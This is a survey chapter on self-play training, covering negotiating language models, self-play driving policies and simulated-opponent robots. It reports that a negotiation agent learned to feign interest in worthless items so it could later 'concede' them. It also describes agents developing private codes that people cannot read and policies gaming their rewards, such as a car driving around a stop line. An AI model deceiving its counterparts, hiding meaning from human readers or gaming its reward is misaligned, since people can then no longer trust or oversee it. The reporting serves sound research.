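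## Language models that negotiate with copies of themselves

Like Cicero, the agents in an earlier Facebook experiment learned their English from people. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small language models to bargain over a few objects. When both models learned at the same time, their messages diverged from human language.

In the game, two players divide five to seven items, which are books, hats and balls. The full set is worth 10 points to each player, but they value the items differently and can't see each other's values. After chatting, each player separately records the split they think they agreed on. If the records conflict, both score zero. The models first learned to imitate people from 5,808 human negotiations. They then trained further by reinforcement learning, with their own score as the reward.

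### Why a reward for the deal allows drift

That reward depends only on the final split. If both agents swapped the meanings of "hat" and "ball", every deal would come out as before and earn the same reward, but a person would misunderstand both of them. English is one of a vast number of codes that would work equally well, much like the nine interchangeable levers in the lever game. Imitation starts the agents off in English, but the reward does nothing to keep them using it.

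This gradual loss of human language is called language drift. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured it with two translation agents. The first turned French captions into English, the second turned that English into German, and the reward depended only on the German. The paper scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Training raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 but lowered the English score from 27.2 to 12.4.

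Abandoning English added only about two points to the agents' German score. When the researchers froze the first agent and trained only the second, the score still reached 22.4, so most of the improvement came from the second agent's practice with captions.

### Keeping the words and their meanings

To limit drift, Lewis and colleagues had the learning agent negotiate with a frozen model that imitated people, and they trained the agent on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. The agent's messages stayed readable, but it learned to bargain with the frozen model rather than with people. Some versions also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible messages.

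| Agent | Score with the imitation model | Score with people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning produced agents that kept rephrasing the same demand. The imitation model tended to give in to these demands, but people often left without a deal. When the planning version reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points to the person's 7.1. It also learned to feign interest in worthless items so that it could later "concede" them.

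Lee and colleagues later tried to preserve the language more directly by adding a reward for plausible English. This brought the English score back to between 21.6 and 25.1, depending on the text used to define "plausible", and raised the German score to about 27. But a reward for fluency doesn't preserve meaning. In their example, an agent could say "democracy is a political system" when it means two elephants and a lion. Adding a reward for messages that matched the captioned photograph raised the English score further, to as much as 26.2.

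In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) copied an agent, trained the copy briefly on the task, and had the original imitate the copy's messages for a limited number of steps. They then repeated the cycle. An agent that imitates only briefly picks up regular patterns more readily than odd habits, so it kept more of its original language while improving at the task.

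Another option is to take strategy away from the language model. In the freight-pricing system described in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), a fixed program computes every price, and the language model only writes the words.

Messages in perfect English can still contain a private code. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) studied a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick the right one. A pair that invented its own language succeeded 98% of the time, but people who read the speaker's messages did no better than chance.

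Lazaridou and colleagues then restricted the speaker to captions that people had written for the target picture, so that every message was fluent and true. As they let training change more parts of the two agents, the artificial listener's success rose from 88% to 96%, while human listeners' success fell from 92% to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the artificial listener still picked the right one. The two agents had evidently attached some extra meaning to the sentence, which the researchers call pragmatic drift. Checks on grammar or accuracy can't detect it, because the sentence is grammatical and true.

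A listener that did not learn alongside the speaker was a much better predictor of how people would do. Three of the four types of speaker also did better with people after training with this fixed listener, although one improved by only one percentage point.

### Changing the payoffs of one game

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to the Facebook game with GPT-3.5, then the most capable model that the public could fine-tune. If *X* and *Y* are the values of the two players' items, the first player's reward was

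*X* + λ*Y*.

With λ = 0, each player is scored only on their own items, as in the original game. With λ = 1, both players receive the total of both scores, so they should cooperate. With λ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss.

Two copies of the model played 500 games in each round. The researchers kept the dialogues that scored above average, fine-tuned the model to imitate them, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. The main experiments used no human examples of the game.

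| Game | Partner | Score before | Score after | Deals before | Deals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Cooperative | person | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |
| Original | copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Original | person | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |

The cooperative score with people is the model's peak, before a decline in the last rounds. Scores in the cooperative game rose 17-fold with copies but only 2.5-fold with people, and scores in the original game rose 14-fold with copies but only 6-fold with people. These multiples make the transfer look worse than it was, because the trained model's scores with people were not far below its scores with copies, while the starting scores differed much more. In the cooperative game, people helped the untrained model by suggesting what it should propose, so it began at 4.6 with them, compared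 with 0.7 with copies. They had less reason to help in the original game.

Before training, GPT-3.5 invented items, got its own values wrong and broke the format rules, and two copies agreed on a valid split in only 6.8% of games. GPT-4 scored 8.8 in the cooperative game and 4.3 in the original without any training. Self-play mainly taught GPT-3.5 to follow the rules and finish the game. In the original game with people, a completed deal was worth about 6 points to the model both before and after training. Liao and colleagues likewise found no improvement over the rounds once they excluded games without a deal. After training, just over half of the model's games with people in the original version still ended in no deal or in a deal that could have been better for one player without making the other worse off.

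Fine-tuning on 300 human games gave a score of 4.8 with people, almost the same as self-play achieved when it started from the untrained model. Two rounds of self-play after that fine-tuning raised the score to 5.7, and a third lowered it slightly.

Self-play worked worst in the strictly competitive version, although it is the only one of the three that is zero-sum. The trained copies reached more deals with each other, but in preliminary tests they failed to agree with people in about 95% of games. They also did not improve against GPT-4. The model had learned to write down its opponent's share instead of its own. If one copy should get two of three books, it writes "one" and the other copy writes "two". The numbers still add up to three, so the game accepts the deal. When a person takes the other copy's place and correctly writes "one", the numbers add up to only two and there is no deal.

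This failure is consistent with the minimax theorem. A player who always claims every item can't score below zero in this game, because the result is either no deal or a complete victory. Failing to agree is therefore not necessarily bad play, but it left the researchers with few successful games to train on. Liao and colleagues think this is how such an odd habit could spread.

### Newer bargaining and social agents

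Newer models rarely struggle to complete a simple deal, so researchers can now study what kind of negotiator training produces. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models in games where both players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to take more. The games included a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the actions and a coin-dividing game in which players exchange messages about how much the coins are worth to them. Language models tend to start out cooperative, but ordinary reinforcement learning made them greedy in every game.

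Piche and colleagues changed the learning rule so that training favours actions that also help the partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and discourages them when it has done worse. The agents also played against stored earlier versions of themselves. They learned to cooperate with cooperative partners and punish greedy ones, and an opponent trained against a frozen version of an agent failed to exploit it.

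In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer against a seller that started as the same model but never learned. The environment stopped the seller from going below its cost. The buyer received a reward of 1 for paying no more than that cost and 0 for paying its full budget or walking away. It first learned to make very low opening offers, which led to deadlock, and then to make concessions and argue for its price.

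On new products, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.77 with the seller from training and 0.41 with GPT-5.4 as the seller. GPT-5.4 earned only 0.18 as a buyer against the same GPT-5.4 seller, so the trained buyer kept much of its skill. But it reached deals less often with the new seller, 75% of the time instead of 92%, and its reward fell to 0.12 with a seller that refused nearly every offer. All these sellers were language models, and in the Facebook study, people were much quicker than the simulated partner to abandon a stubborn bargainer.

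Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, tested everyday coordination. In one example, Maya asks her colleague Leo to help with a client pitch. He should review her slides if she can attend and present if she can't. Each of the 180 scenarios has two versions that differ in one private fact, and no plan is correct in both. After talking, both agents separately record their plan. An interaction succeeds only if a program confirms that the records match and satisfy everyone's conditions, and a language model confirms that the conversation supports them.

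The training method uses the paired worlds to identify which turns in a conversation helped. After each turn, the agent states the plan it would record. Until Leo knows whether Maya can attend, he has no basis for choosing different plans in the two worlds, and a single plan can fit only one of them. The method gives credit to the turn after which each world's plan fits that world but not the other. It subtracts the same amount from the final reward, so the conversation's total reward doesn't change.

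Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a frozen copy of its original version as the partner. Its success rate with that partner rose from 20.4% to 28.3%. When paired with a copy of itself, the trained agent also succeeded 28.3% of the time, compared with 21.9% for two untrained copies, so it had not come to depend on its training partner. In the test with copies, it scored only about one percentage point higher than an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which is within the variation between repeated tests.

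Without further training, the trained agent also received higher ratings than the untrained model in SOTOPIA, a separate set of role-played social situations, whether its partner was a copy of itself or GPT-4o. The researchers trained new agents for two other tasks, recommending hotels and restaurants and dividing camping supplies. Agreement on the camping supplies rose from 36% to 64%, which shows that the training method carries over to another task, but not that the original policy does.

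The trained model remained far behind GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which succeeded more than 80% of the time without this training. A language model rated how well speakers achieved their goals, but across 13 models, 36% of the highly rated conversations failed the stricter check. An agent trained only to earn such ratings would often receive a high reward for a plan that did not work.

### Does human text supply the shared conventions?

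Hanabi agents trained from scratch often can't understand agents from another training run. Liao and colleagues suggest that pretrained language models may have an advantage because they learned from text by many different people. A model playing with its own copy might therefore behave more like a varied population of partners. GPT-3.5's cooperative scores were only slightly lower with people than with copies, which fits this idea.

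That is limited evidence, because the training lasted only ten rounds and mostly taught the model to follow the rules. The model had little time or need to develop a private code. Self-play did produce such a code in the strictly competitive game, despite the model's knowledge of English. The code concerned a list of three numbers whose meaning came from the game's instructions, not from everyday language. Language models may also lack knowledge of specialised human conventions. DeepSeek-R1 scored much better with human-like Hanabi partners when its instructions explained their conventions.

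Pretraining seems to give models a common starting point for ordinary conversation, but the "Mike has a hat" example shows how joint training can move them away from it even when the words they use stay the same. The 2026 studies by Liu and Kang reduce this risk by keeping the partner fixed, and their tests used language models as partners. A harder test would be to train both sides together for much longer, then pair models from separate runs with each other and with people.

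## Driving policies trained by self-play and tested on recorded human traffic

Drivers, like negotiators, have interests that only partly conflict, since they are going to different places but none of them wants a crash. Each has to anticipate what strangers will do, which might be hard for a policy that has only met copies of itself. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained such a policy at Apple without any human driving data. It outscored the best earlier systems on three standard simulated tests, although the other drivers, most of the roads and the simulators differed from those in training. This is the strongest evidence so far against the claim that self-play transfers poorly.

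### A simulator full of odd drivers

The GIGAFLOW simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each. The policy receives numbers rather than simulated data from cameras or other sensors. These numbers describe its own vehicle, the nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights, and the position, size and velocity of the nearest road users. They don't include where the other road users are going. A single network of about three million parameters controls every car, lorry, bicycle and pedestrian.

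Training took less than ten days and covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. At public cloud prices of under $5 per million km, this would cost less than $8,000.

The reward has nine terms. An agent earns points for reaching waypoints and its destination, keeping to its lane and moving forward. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, reversing, harsh braking or steering, driving against the traffic and taking too long. This reward contains a good deal of human driving knowledge, though Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe it as minimalistic. They also limited red lights to ten seconds in training. Training gives early rewards more weight than late ones, so with longer waits the policy might have learned to run red lights and take the penalty.

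The training relies heavily on domain randomisation, which means varying a simulator's physics, agents or rewards so that a policy can't rely on one setting:

- Vehicles are between 0.8 and 7 metres long and respond differently to the throttle and steering.
- Eight synthetic maps with 136 km of road become 128 maps through stretching, skewing and mirroring.
- Traffic lights have random timings, and a fifth of training episodes have no working lights at all.
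- Up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason.
- Each agent has its own random weights for most of the reward terms. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few are willing to drive against the traffic.

Each agent receives its own reward weights but not those of the other drivers, so it has to handle traffic without observing their priorities. In Fictitious Co-Play, by contrast, the training partners all had the same reward.

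In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe a later attempt to build a similar system. They report that their policies made no meaningful progress in another simulator until training randomly varied how strongly each vehicle responded to steering and acceleration. Without this variation, the policies steered too much or too little.

### Results on three benchmarks

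Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on all three benchmarks without further training. CARLA has routes of one to three kilometres through synthetic towns, with staged hazards such as a pedestrian who steps into the road. GIGAFLOW's training maps were variants of CARLA's, so this benchmark differs from training mainly in the other drivers and the simulator. nuPlan and Waymax use maps of real roads and begin each short scene from recorded traffic. The nuPlan recordings come from Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and Waymax uses Waymo's recordings from several US cities.

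| Benchmark | Best earlier system | Its score | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | hand-designed expert | 90 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | hand-designed expert | 92 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | hand-designed expert | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan | Diffusion-ES | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | imitation | 94.3 | 99.2 |

The GIGAFLOW team produced the CARLA scores for the earlier expert in its own runs and devised the overall Waymax score, which combines progress with the share of scenes free of collisions and road departures. Still, it is impressive that one policy beat systems designed for each benchmark, because the benchmarks define good driving quite differently. For example, CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as much as a collision, while nuPlan doesn't penalize it at all.

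The policy had a collision in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers reviewed all 187 collisions and judged that the policy was at fault and could have avoided the collision in only five. In most of the others, another car swerved into it or the scene began with the vehicles already overlapping.

The paper's abstract says the policy was tested "amidst human drivers", which is too strong. The other cars start where the recordings place them, but are then controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. In nuPlan these cars follow the centre of a lane, and in Waymax they follow the recorded path at a speed set by the formula. The results therefore show that the policy transfers to new roads and rule-driven cars, but provide less evidence about how it performs among human drivers.

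The paper's most striking figure is even weaker evidence of how the policy would drive among people. In a long simulation, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving, or about three million km, between incidents, while US drivers average around 829,000 km per crash reported to the police. But every other driver in the simulation was a copy of the policy, set to drive cautiously, so the result, like DORA's success in Diplomacy, shows how well the policy performs among its own copies. The researchers also removed the random disturbances from the physics and let the policy make decisions more than four times as often as in training.

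A separate test measured how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. GIGAFLOW scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best system trained on human driving and 0.72 for the recordings themselves. GIGAFLOW also beat several other systems trained on human driving, so its driving was fairly human-like overall.

Other groups have had mixed success with the same approach. *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, describes an open-source version that matches the original's benchmark results and can train on one GPU. The two policies trained by Sisask and colleagues scored 29 and 30 on CARLA's official routes, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93, though the better one reached 96.4 on Waymax. Their networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and had 57 and 630 years of driving experience. Scale probably explains part of the gap, since GIGAFLOW needed at least 90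 million km of driving to master many of its skills. Differences in the maps and rewards also contributed.

### Why copying errors compound

A policy that imitates people accurately can still drive badly, because each mistake changes the situation it faces next. Suppose it drives for *T* steps and, in situations like those in the recordings it learned from, makes a mistake with probability *e* at each step. A mistake may take it somewhere no recorded driver went, such as too close to the road edge, where it has no example to copy. In the worst case, it drives badly from then on and receives a penalty of 1 at each step.

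The probability that the first mistake comes at step *t* is at most *e*, and the cost from that point is at most *T* − *t* + 1. Adding up the possibilities gives an expected total cost of at most

*e*[*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1] = *eT*(*T* + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of *T*. Ross and Bagnell published a bound of this kind in 2010. If the policy can always recover within *k* steps, each mistake costs at most *k*. The expected total is then at most *ekT*, which grows only in proportion to the length of the drive.

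For example, suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong. The first formula gives about 5 bad steps for a ten-second drive (100 steps) and about 500 for a 100-second drive, a hundredfold increase for a drive ten times as long. The formula overcounts once mistakes become likely, and a car that never recovers would average about 368 bad steps on the longer drive. A car that always recovers within ten steps would average at most 1 bad step on the short drive and 10 on the long one.

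Self-play teaches recovery because the policy trains in the situations that its own mistakes create. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), two versions of the same driving network start close to the road edge. The one trained by self-play slows down and steers back into its lane, while the one trained by imitation turns too little and drifts off the road.

But any reinforcement learning in a simulator can provide this practice, whether or not the other drivers are copies of the policy. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy that trained alone among recorded and rule-driven cars with policies that also trained with up to ten copies of themselves. Self-play showed no consistent advantage. Some of GIGAFLOW's success may therefore come from huge amounts of varied practice rather than from self-play.

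### What 30 minutes of human driving adds

A self-taught policy rewarded only for arriving safely can learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. One remedy is human-regularised self-play, which also kept the Diplomacy agents close to human habits. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied it to driving. Their agents became more human-like and coordinated better with recorded traffic, but the simulator was so slow that 140 million steps in 200 scenes took five days.

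Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, ran 20 billion steps in 15 hours on one consumer GPU. They first trained a small imitation policy on as little as 30 minutes of driving from Waymo's recordings, then trained a new policy by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. The rest of the reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

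In the main test, the policy controls one car while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. This traffic is human, unlike the rule-driven cars in the GIGAFLOW tests, but it can't react to the policy's car. A replayed car may hit that car from behind, so the researchers separately counted the collisions that the policy caused.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions with replayed traffic | Collisions among copies |
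|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Self-play | none | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Human-regularised self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% |

A policy trained by plain self-play caused only slightly more collisions in human traffic than a leading imitation method trained on 52 days of driving. Adding 30 minutes of human data to self-play cut the collision rate by two-thirds. The remaining collisions were also less severe, with the change in speed exceeding 15 miles per hour in 2% of at-fault collisions, compared with 23% under plain self-play. The policy regularised with human data kept larger gaps and took 64 steps on average to finish a scene, compared with 38 for the plain self-play policy.

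But with the penalty, the car left the road in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%, so the share of scenes it completed without a collision or road departure stayed at about 97%. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the regularised policies caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained agents directly in replayed human traffic. These agents had the fewest at-fault collisions in that traffic, 0.2% to 0.3%, but their rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2% when copies of the policy controlled every car. Training in replayed traffic is evidently better preparation than self-play for traffic that is known in advance, but self-play may help when other drivers react.

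*SPACeR* (2025) guides self-play with a large model of human driving trained on Waymo's full collection. The 30-minute result suggests that a guide trained on much less human data can be enough to avoid the strangest habits.

### Moving to a new city

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, used a similar penalty to adapt a policy from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the left. They trained an imitation policy on 3,200 recorded scenes from Boston, then continued its training by self-play on maps of Singapore, using the penalty to keep it close to the Boston policy. They took traffic density and speed figures from the Singapore recordings but did not train the policy on human driving there.

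In the table, success means getting within two metres of a destination in nine seconds, with the policy controlling all moving vehicles. Realism measures resemblance to recorded Singapore traffic, and the actual human driving scored 0.858.

| Training | Success in Singapore | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation in Boston | 42% | 0.680 |
| Imitation in Singapore | 55% | 0.701 |
| Imitation in Boston, then self-play on Singapore maps | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
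| Self-play alone on Singapore maps | about 99% | 0.65–0.70 |

Self-play without a human starting point was best at reaching destinations, but it drove less like a human. The combined method did well on both measures and came close to a version that learned from 3,200 recordings of Singapore drivers.

When Wang and colleagues ran the self-play stage on Boston maps instead of Singapore maps, the policy improved somewhat in Singapore but remained far behind the one that had practised on local maps. The training method therefore transferred between cities much better than the trained policy did. Driving on the other side of the road explains little of the difficulty, because mirroring the Singapore maps raised the original Boston policy's success rate only from 42% to 44%. The cities also differ in their junctions, lane widths and traffic.

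Wang and colleagues then used cross-play to check for private conventions. They paired policies from five training runs at 19 stages of training, and the average success rate never differed from self-play by more than 0.3 percentage points. Hanabi agents trained by plain self-play had failed the same kind of test, but the two cases are not quite comparable, because all five driving runs started from the same imitation policy and were penalized for deviating from it. The result shows that a shared human starting point can prevent private conventions, but it doesn't show that pure self-play would avoid them.

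Success also fell when the other cars replayed human driving, though the adapted policy still did far better than the original. The researchers suggest that some manoeuvres, such as merging, had come to depend on other cars making room. As in Hanabi, good cross-play scores don't guarantee equally good results with people.

### Why driving may suit self-play

Driving has several features of a closed game. Fairly simple equations describe how a car moves at ordinary speeds, so a simulator can be both fast and reasonably accurate. A program can detect collisions and road departures from geometry alone, without a human judge. Drivers can watch one another and adjust, as cooks can in Overcooked. Unlike allies in Diplomacy, they rarely need a stranger to carry out a detailed joint plan.

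Maps and road rules also settle many conventions that agents would otherwise have to develop through self-play. Unlike the equal levers in the lever game, a traffic lane has a direction, and GIGAFLOW penalises most agents for driving against it. Agents from separate training runs therefore have little freedom to settle on different sides of the road.

When the reward leaves out a traffic rule, copies of a policy can coordinate without following it. Sisask and colleagues gave their policy no reward for giving way at the lines where side roads meet main roads. They then staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, with the policy driving both. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome of only one encounter. This works when the policy drives both cars, but a person driving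 on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait.

A rule in the reward can also fail if the simulator represents it badly. The stop line did not cover the oncoming lane, so the same policy sometimes drove around it in that lane to avoid the penalty for running a red light. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding more precise penalties where they can define the rule, and using human data where they can't. For example, they have not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car has given way properly.

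### From simulation to the road

GIGAFLOW's policy receives a list of positions and speeds, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. *TerraTransfer* (2026) describes one way to bridge this gap, using a self-play policy trained on road maps to teach a system that drives from images. But better perception would not show how nearby people will respond to the car. In simulation, replayed drivers never respond, and rule-driven ones respond in only a few ways.

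Sisask and colleagues trained their policy on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, because they hope to use it in a real car there. In August 2026 they reported that its rates of collision and road departure were still too high. Their training also assumed the car could detect every object perfectly, even behind walls. It is unclear whether any driving policy trained mainly by self-play has been tested on public roads yet.

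## Robots trained against simulated opponents

Several robots trained in simulators have played games against people. Most play sports, which provide both an opponent and a score. This work grew out of contests between simulated bodies, where the physics stays the same and only the opponent or the task changes.

### Simulated wrestlers

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents with simulated four-legged and humanoid bodies. The contests were a race to opposite ends of a field, a runner against a blocker, sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. Agents generally gained 1,000 points for a win and lost 1,000 for a defeat. An agent that can't walk almost never wins, so during the first 10–15% of training the agents also earned points for basics such as standing and moving forward. They trained against randomly chosen older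 versions of their opponents. When agents trained only against the latest version, one side sometimes got so far ahead that the other never recovered.

The agents learned to tackle, duck and feint, although the rewards did not specify these skills. One ability also transferred to a new task. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* reports that an agent trained to sumo wrestle stayed upright when pushed by simulated wind, which it had never encountered and could not sense, while agents trained only to walk fell over immediately. Being pushed by an opponent evidently prepared the wrestler for the wind. But the walkers had presumably never practised being pushed, so the test doesn't show that the pushes had to come from a copy of the agent.

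Transfer to new opponents was less reliable. OpenAI found that agents learned to counter particular opponents and failed against others, so it trained each agent against several.

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested the resulting agents by training adversaries against frozen copies of them, the method that later beat KataGo. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as its victim. In the contest between a runner and a blocker, the adversarial blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, yet the runner failed to get past it.

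| Blocker | What the runner observes | Blocker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | blocker's real position | 47% |
| Adversary | blocker's real position | 86% |
| Normal | a fixed, typical position | 78% |
| Adversary | a fixed, typical position | 1% |

The runner did much better when it could not see the adversary, so the adversary was winning because of how its posture affected the runner's network, not by getting in the way. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this, because a limp opponent and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of games.

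In sumo, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, fewer than ordinary opponents won.

The original rewards may have helped to hide the runner's weakness. A blocker that stopped the runner earned 1,000 points if it was standing at the end and nothing if it was on the ground. Self-play therefore gave blockers little incentive to learn the trick and runners little practice against it.

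Further training against the adversary protected the victim from that adversary, but a new adversary soon beat the victim, this time by physically obstructing it. Gleave and colleagues hoped that repeating the process might protect against a wide range of attacks. KataGo later went through nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, with discouraging results.

### Friction, delay and sensing

A policy transferred from a simulator to a physical robot also has to handle errors in the simulated physics. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, a step that was safe in simulation can make the robot fall. Delays make the policy act on old information, and a table-tennis ball travelling at 20 metres a second moves 20 cm in a hundredth of a second. Sensors also drift, so a joint may be a few degrees from its measured position. Small errors like these can compound, as they can in driving.

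In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues at Google DeepMind transferred soccer skills from simulation to physical humanoid robots 51 cm tall, which played one against one on a small pitch. The researchers first trained one policy to get up from the ground and another to score against an opponent that fell over almost immediately. They then trained a single agent to combine the two skills while playing against earlier copies of itself.

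This preparation was necessary. Without it, agents rewarded only for goals learned to roll to the ball and knock it in with a leg. When the reward also penalised lying on the ground, they learned to get up and stand still.

To make the simulator more accurate, the team ran a real motor with a known load and adjusted the simulated motor until its movements matched. They used domain randomisation for the remaining differences. In each training game, they changed several conditions:

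- Floor friction varied between 0.5 and 1.0.
- Observations arrived 10 to 50 milliseconds late, while the policy chose an action every 25 milliseconds.
- Joint angles were off by up to 2.9 degrees, and the body's motion sensor was slightly out of place.
- The robot carried up to 0.5 kg of extra weight, a seventh of its own.

The researchers also pushed the robot's body at random every one to three seconds. Physical robots running agents trained without these variations and pushes fell every step or two and could not score.

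With them, the policy worked on the physical robots without further training. In a test where the robot had to get up and score within ten seconds, the physical robot succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts and the simulated one in 35 of 50. That difference could easily be due to chance. The physical robot took 28% longer to get up than the simulated one but walked 13% faster, and it walked almost three times as fast as it did with its standard walking program.

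Self-play helped the agents play the game. Haarnoja and colleagues tested agents in simulation against six fixed opponents, and those trained by self-play did slightly better than those trained against the same six. But the transfer to physical robots depended on the varied conditions and the pushes, which would be just as useful to a robot training alone.

The robots also had help they would not have outside the laboratory, where fourteen motion-capture cameras tracked the players and the ball. The policy was so sensitive to battery charge that a robot could play for only five to ten minutes at a time. Full robot soccer is harder still. The first match between two teams of 11 humanoids took place only in 2026, as Smith (2026) reports in *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*.

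### Table tennis against people and between robots

DeepMind's single-arm table-tennis robot played full games against people it had never faced. It has a set of low-level skills, a description of what each can do, and a higher-level program that chooses among them and adapts during the match. Popular Science's *Google set up two robotic arms for a game* reports that the robot won 45% of 29 games. It dominated beginners and won 55% of its games against intermediate players, but advanced players beat it easily.

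The researchers also had two such arms play each other. The arms first learned to cooperate and could eventually keep a rally going for a long time. When the researchers had them compete for points instead, rallies became short, often ending with a shot the other arm couldn't return. The arms learned new tactics but forgot some of their old ones. They improved noticeably once they played people, who kept the ball in play better and gave them a wider variety of shots.

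A weak chess program can play a complete game against a weak copy of itself, but in table tennis one good shot ends the point, and the robot that missed it learns little about how the rally would have continued. Physical robots can't make up for this by playing millions of games in a few hours.

Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Hitter to Player*, found a way around the problem for a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. They split the training into three stages, all in simulation:

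1. The robot learned to return balls from a launcher to any chosen spot on the table.
2. It played rallies against a slightly older copy of itself. The computer chose each player's target without regard to where the opponent was, so neither player was trying to win.
3. The researchers froze the robot's movements and trained a separate policy to choose among nine targets, with a reward mainly for winning points.

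Dong and colleagues checked whether the rallies helped by giving another copy of the stage-one policy the same amount of extra training with the launcher. The policy trained in rallies made more legal returns and placed them more accurately. This is good evidence that self-play helps in learning physical skills, although they tested both policies in simulated rallies rather than against people.

The learned strategy also won 73% of points against a rule that always aimed as far from the opponent as possible, with both sides using identical movements. On the physical robot, the complete system beat one recreational player in three games, 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. Cameras tracked the ball and the player. The simulator did not model spin. Dong and colleagues did not report any games where the robot used a simpler targeting rule against the same person, so it is unclear how much the learned strategy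 contributed to these wins.

Sony's Ace, the strongest robot table tennis player of 2026, trains by reinforcement learning in a simulator. But Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* explains that the simulated situations start from recorded human play. Between February and April 2026, Ace won matches against seven of the eight professionals it faced, including Miu Hirano, a former world number five. These results come from Sony AI's own account, *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), and some of the matches were internal tests without outside umpires.

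Ace had beaten strong amateurs but no professionals in April 2025. Its developers then added shots from matches against better players to its training, and used data from those matches to correct the simulated flight and bounce of the ball. They also enlarged the network and gave the robot stronger motors, so the human data was only one cause of the improvement. Sony AI still says Ace needs to play ever stronger people to gain experience of how they play.

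Ace also chooses among nine kinds of shot, combining three directions with three types of spin, and varies them so that opponents can't easily predict the next one. It reached professional level mainly through better movement and perception, which matter much less in a board game.

### Human demonstrations and Skild's soccer player

Many general-purpose robots learn mainly from human demonstrations, which can cover many tasks that nobody has written a reward for. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects the field to develop as language models did, with very large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. Robots trained against simulated opponents are far more specialised. DeepMind's soccer player, for example, can only play soccer.

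The robotics company Skild AI trains its S1 model on videos of people, sensor-glove recordings, simulation and human-controlled robots. In *Physical Self-Play* (September 2026), the company argues that such models are "capped at human capability" because they learn from human data. It proposes self-play as the way to exceed that limit and compares its work with AlphaGo Zero.

Skild's demonstration is a soccer-playing humanoid. Its policy trained in simulation against recent versions of itself, with scoring as the only objective. The simulated robot could barely walk at first, then learned to get up after a fall, and later to dribble, shield the ball and tackle. After 140 simulated years of training, Skild transferred the policy to a physical robot and filmed it playing a match.

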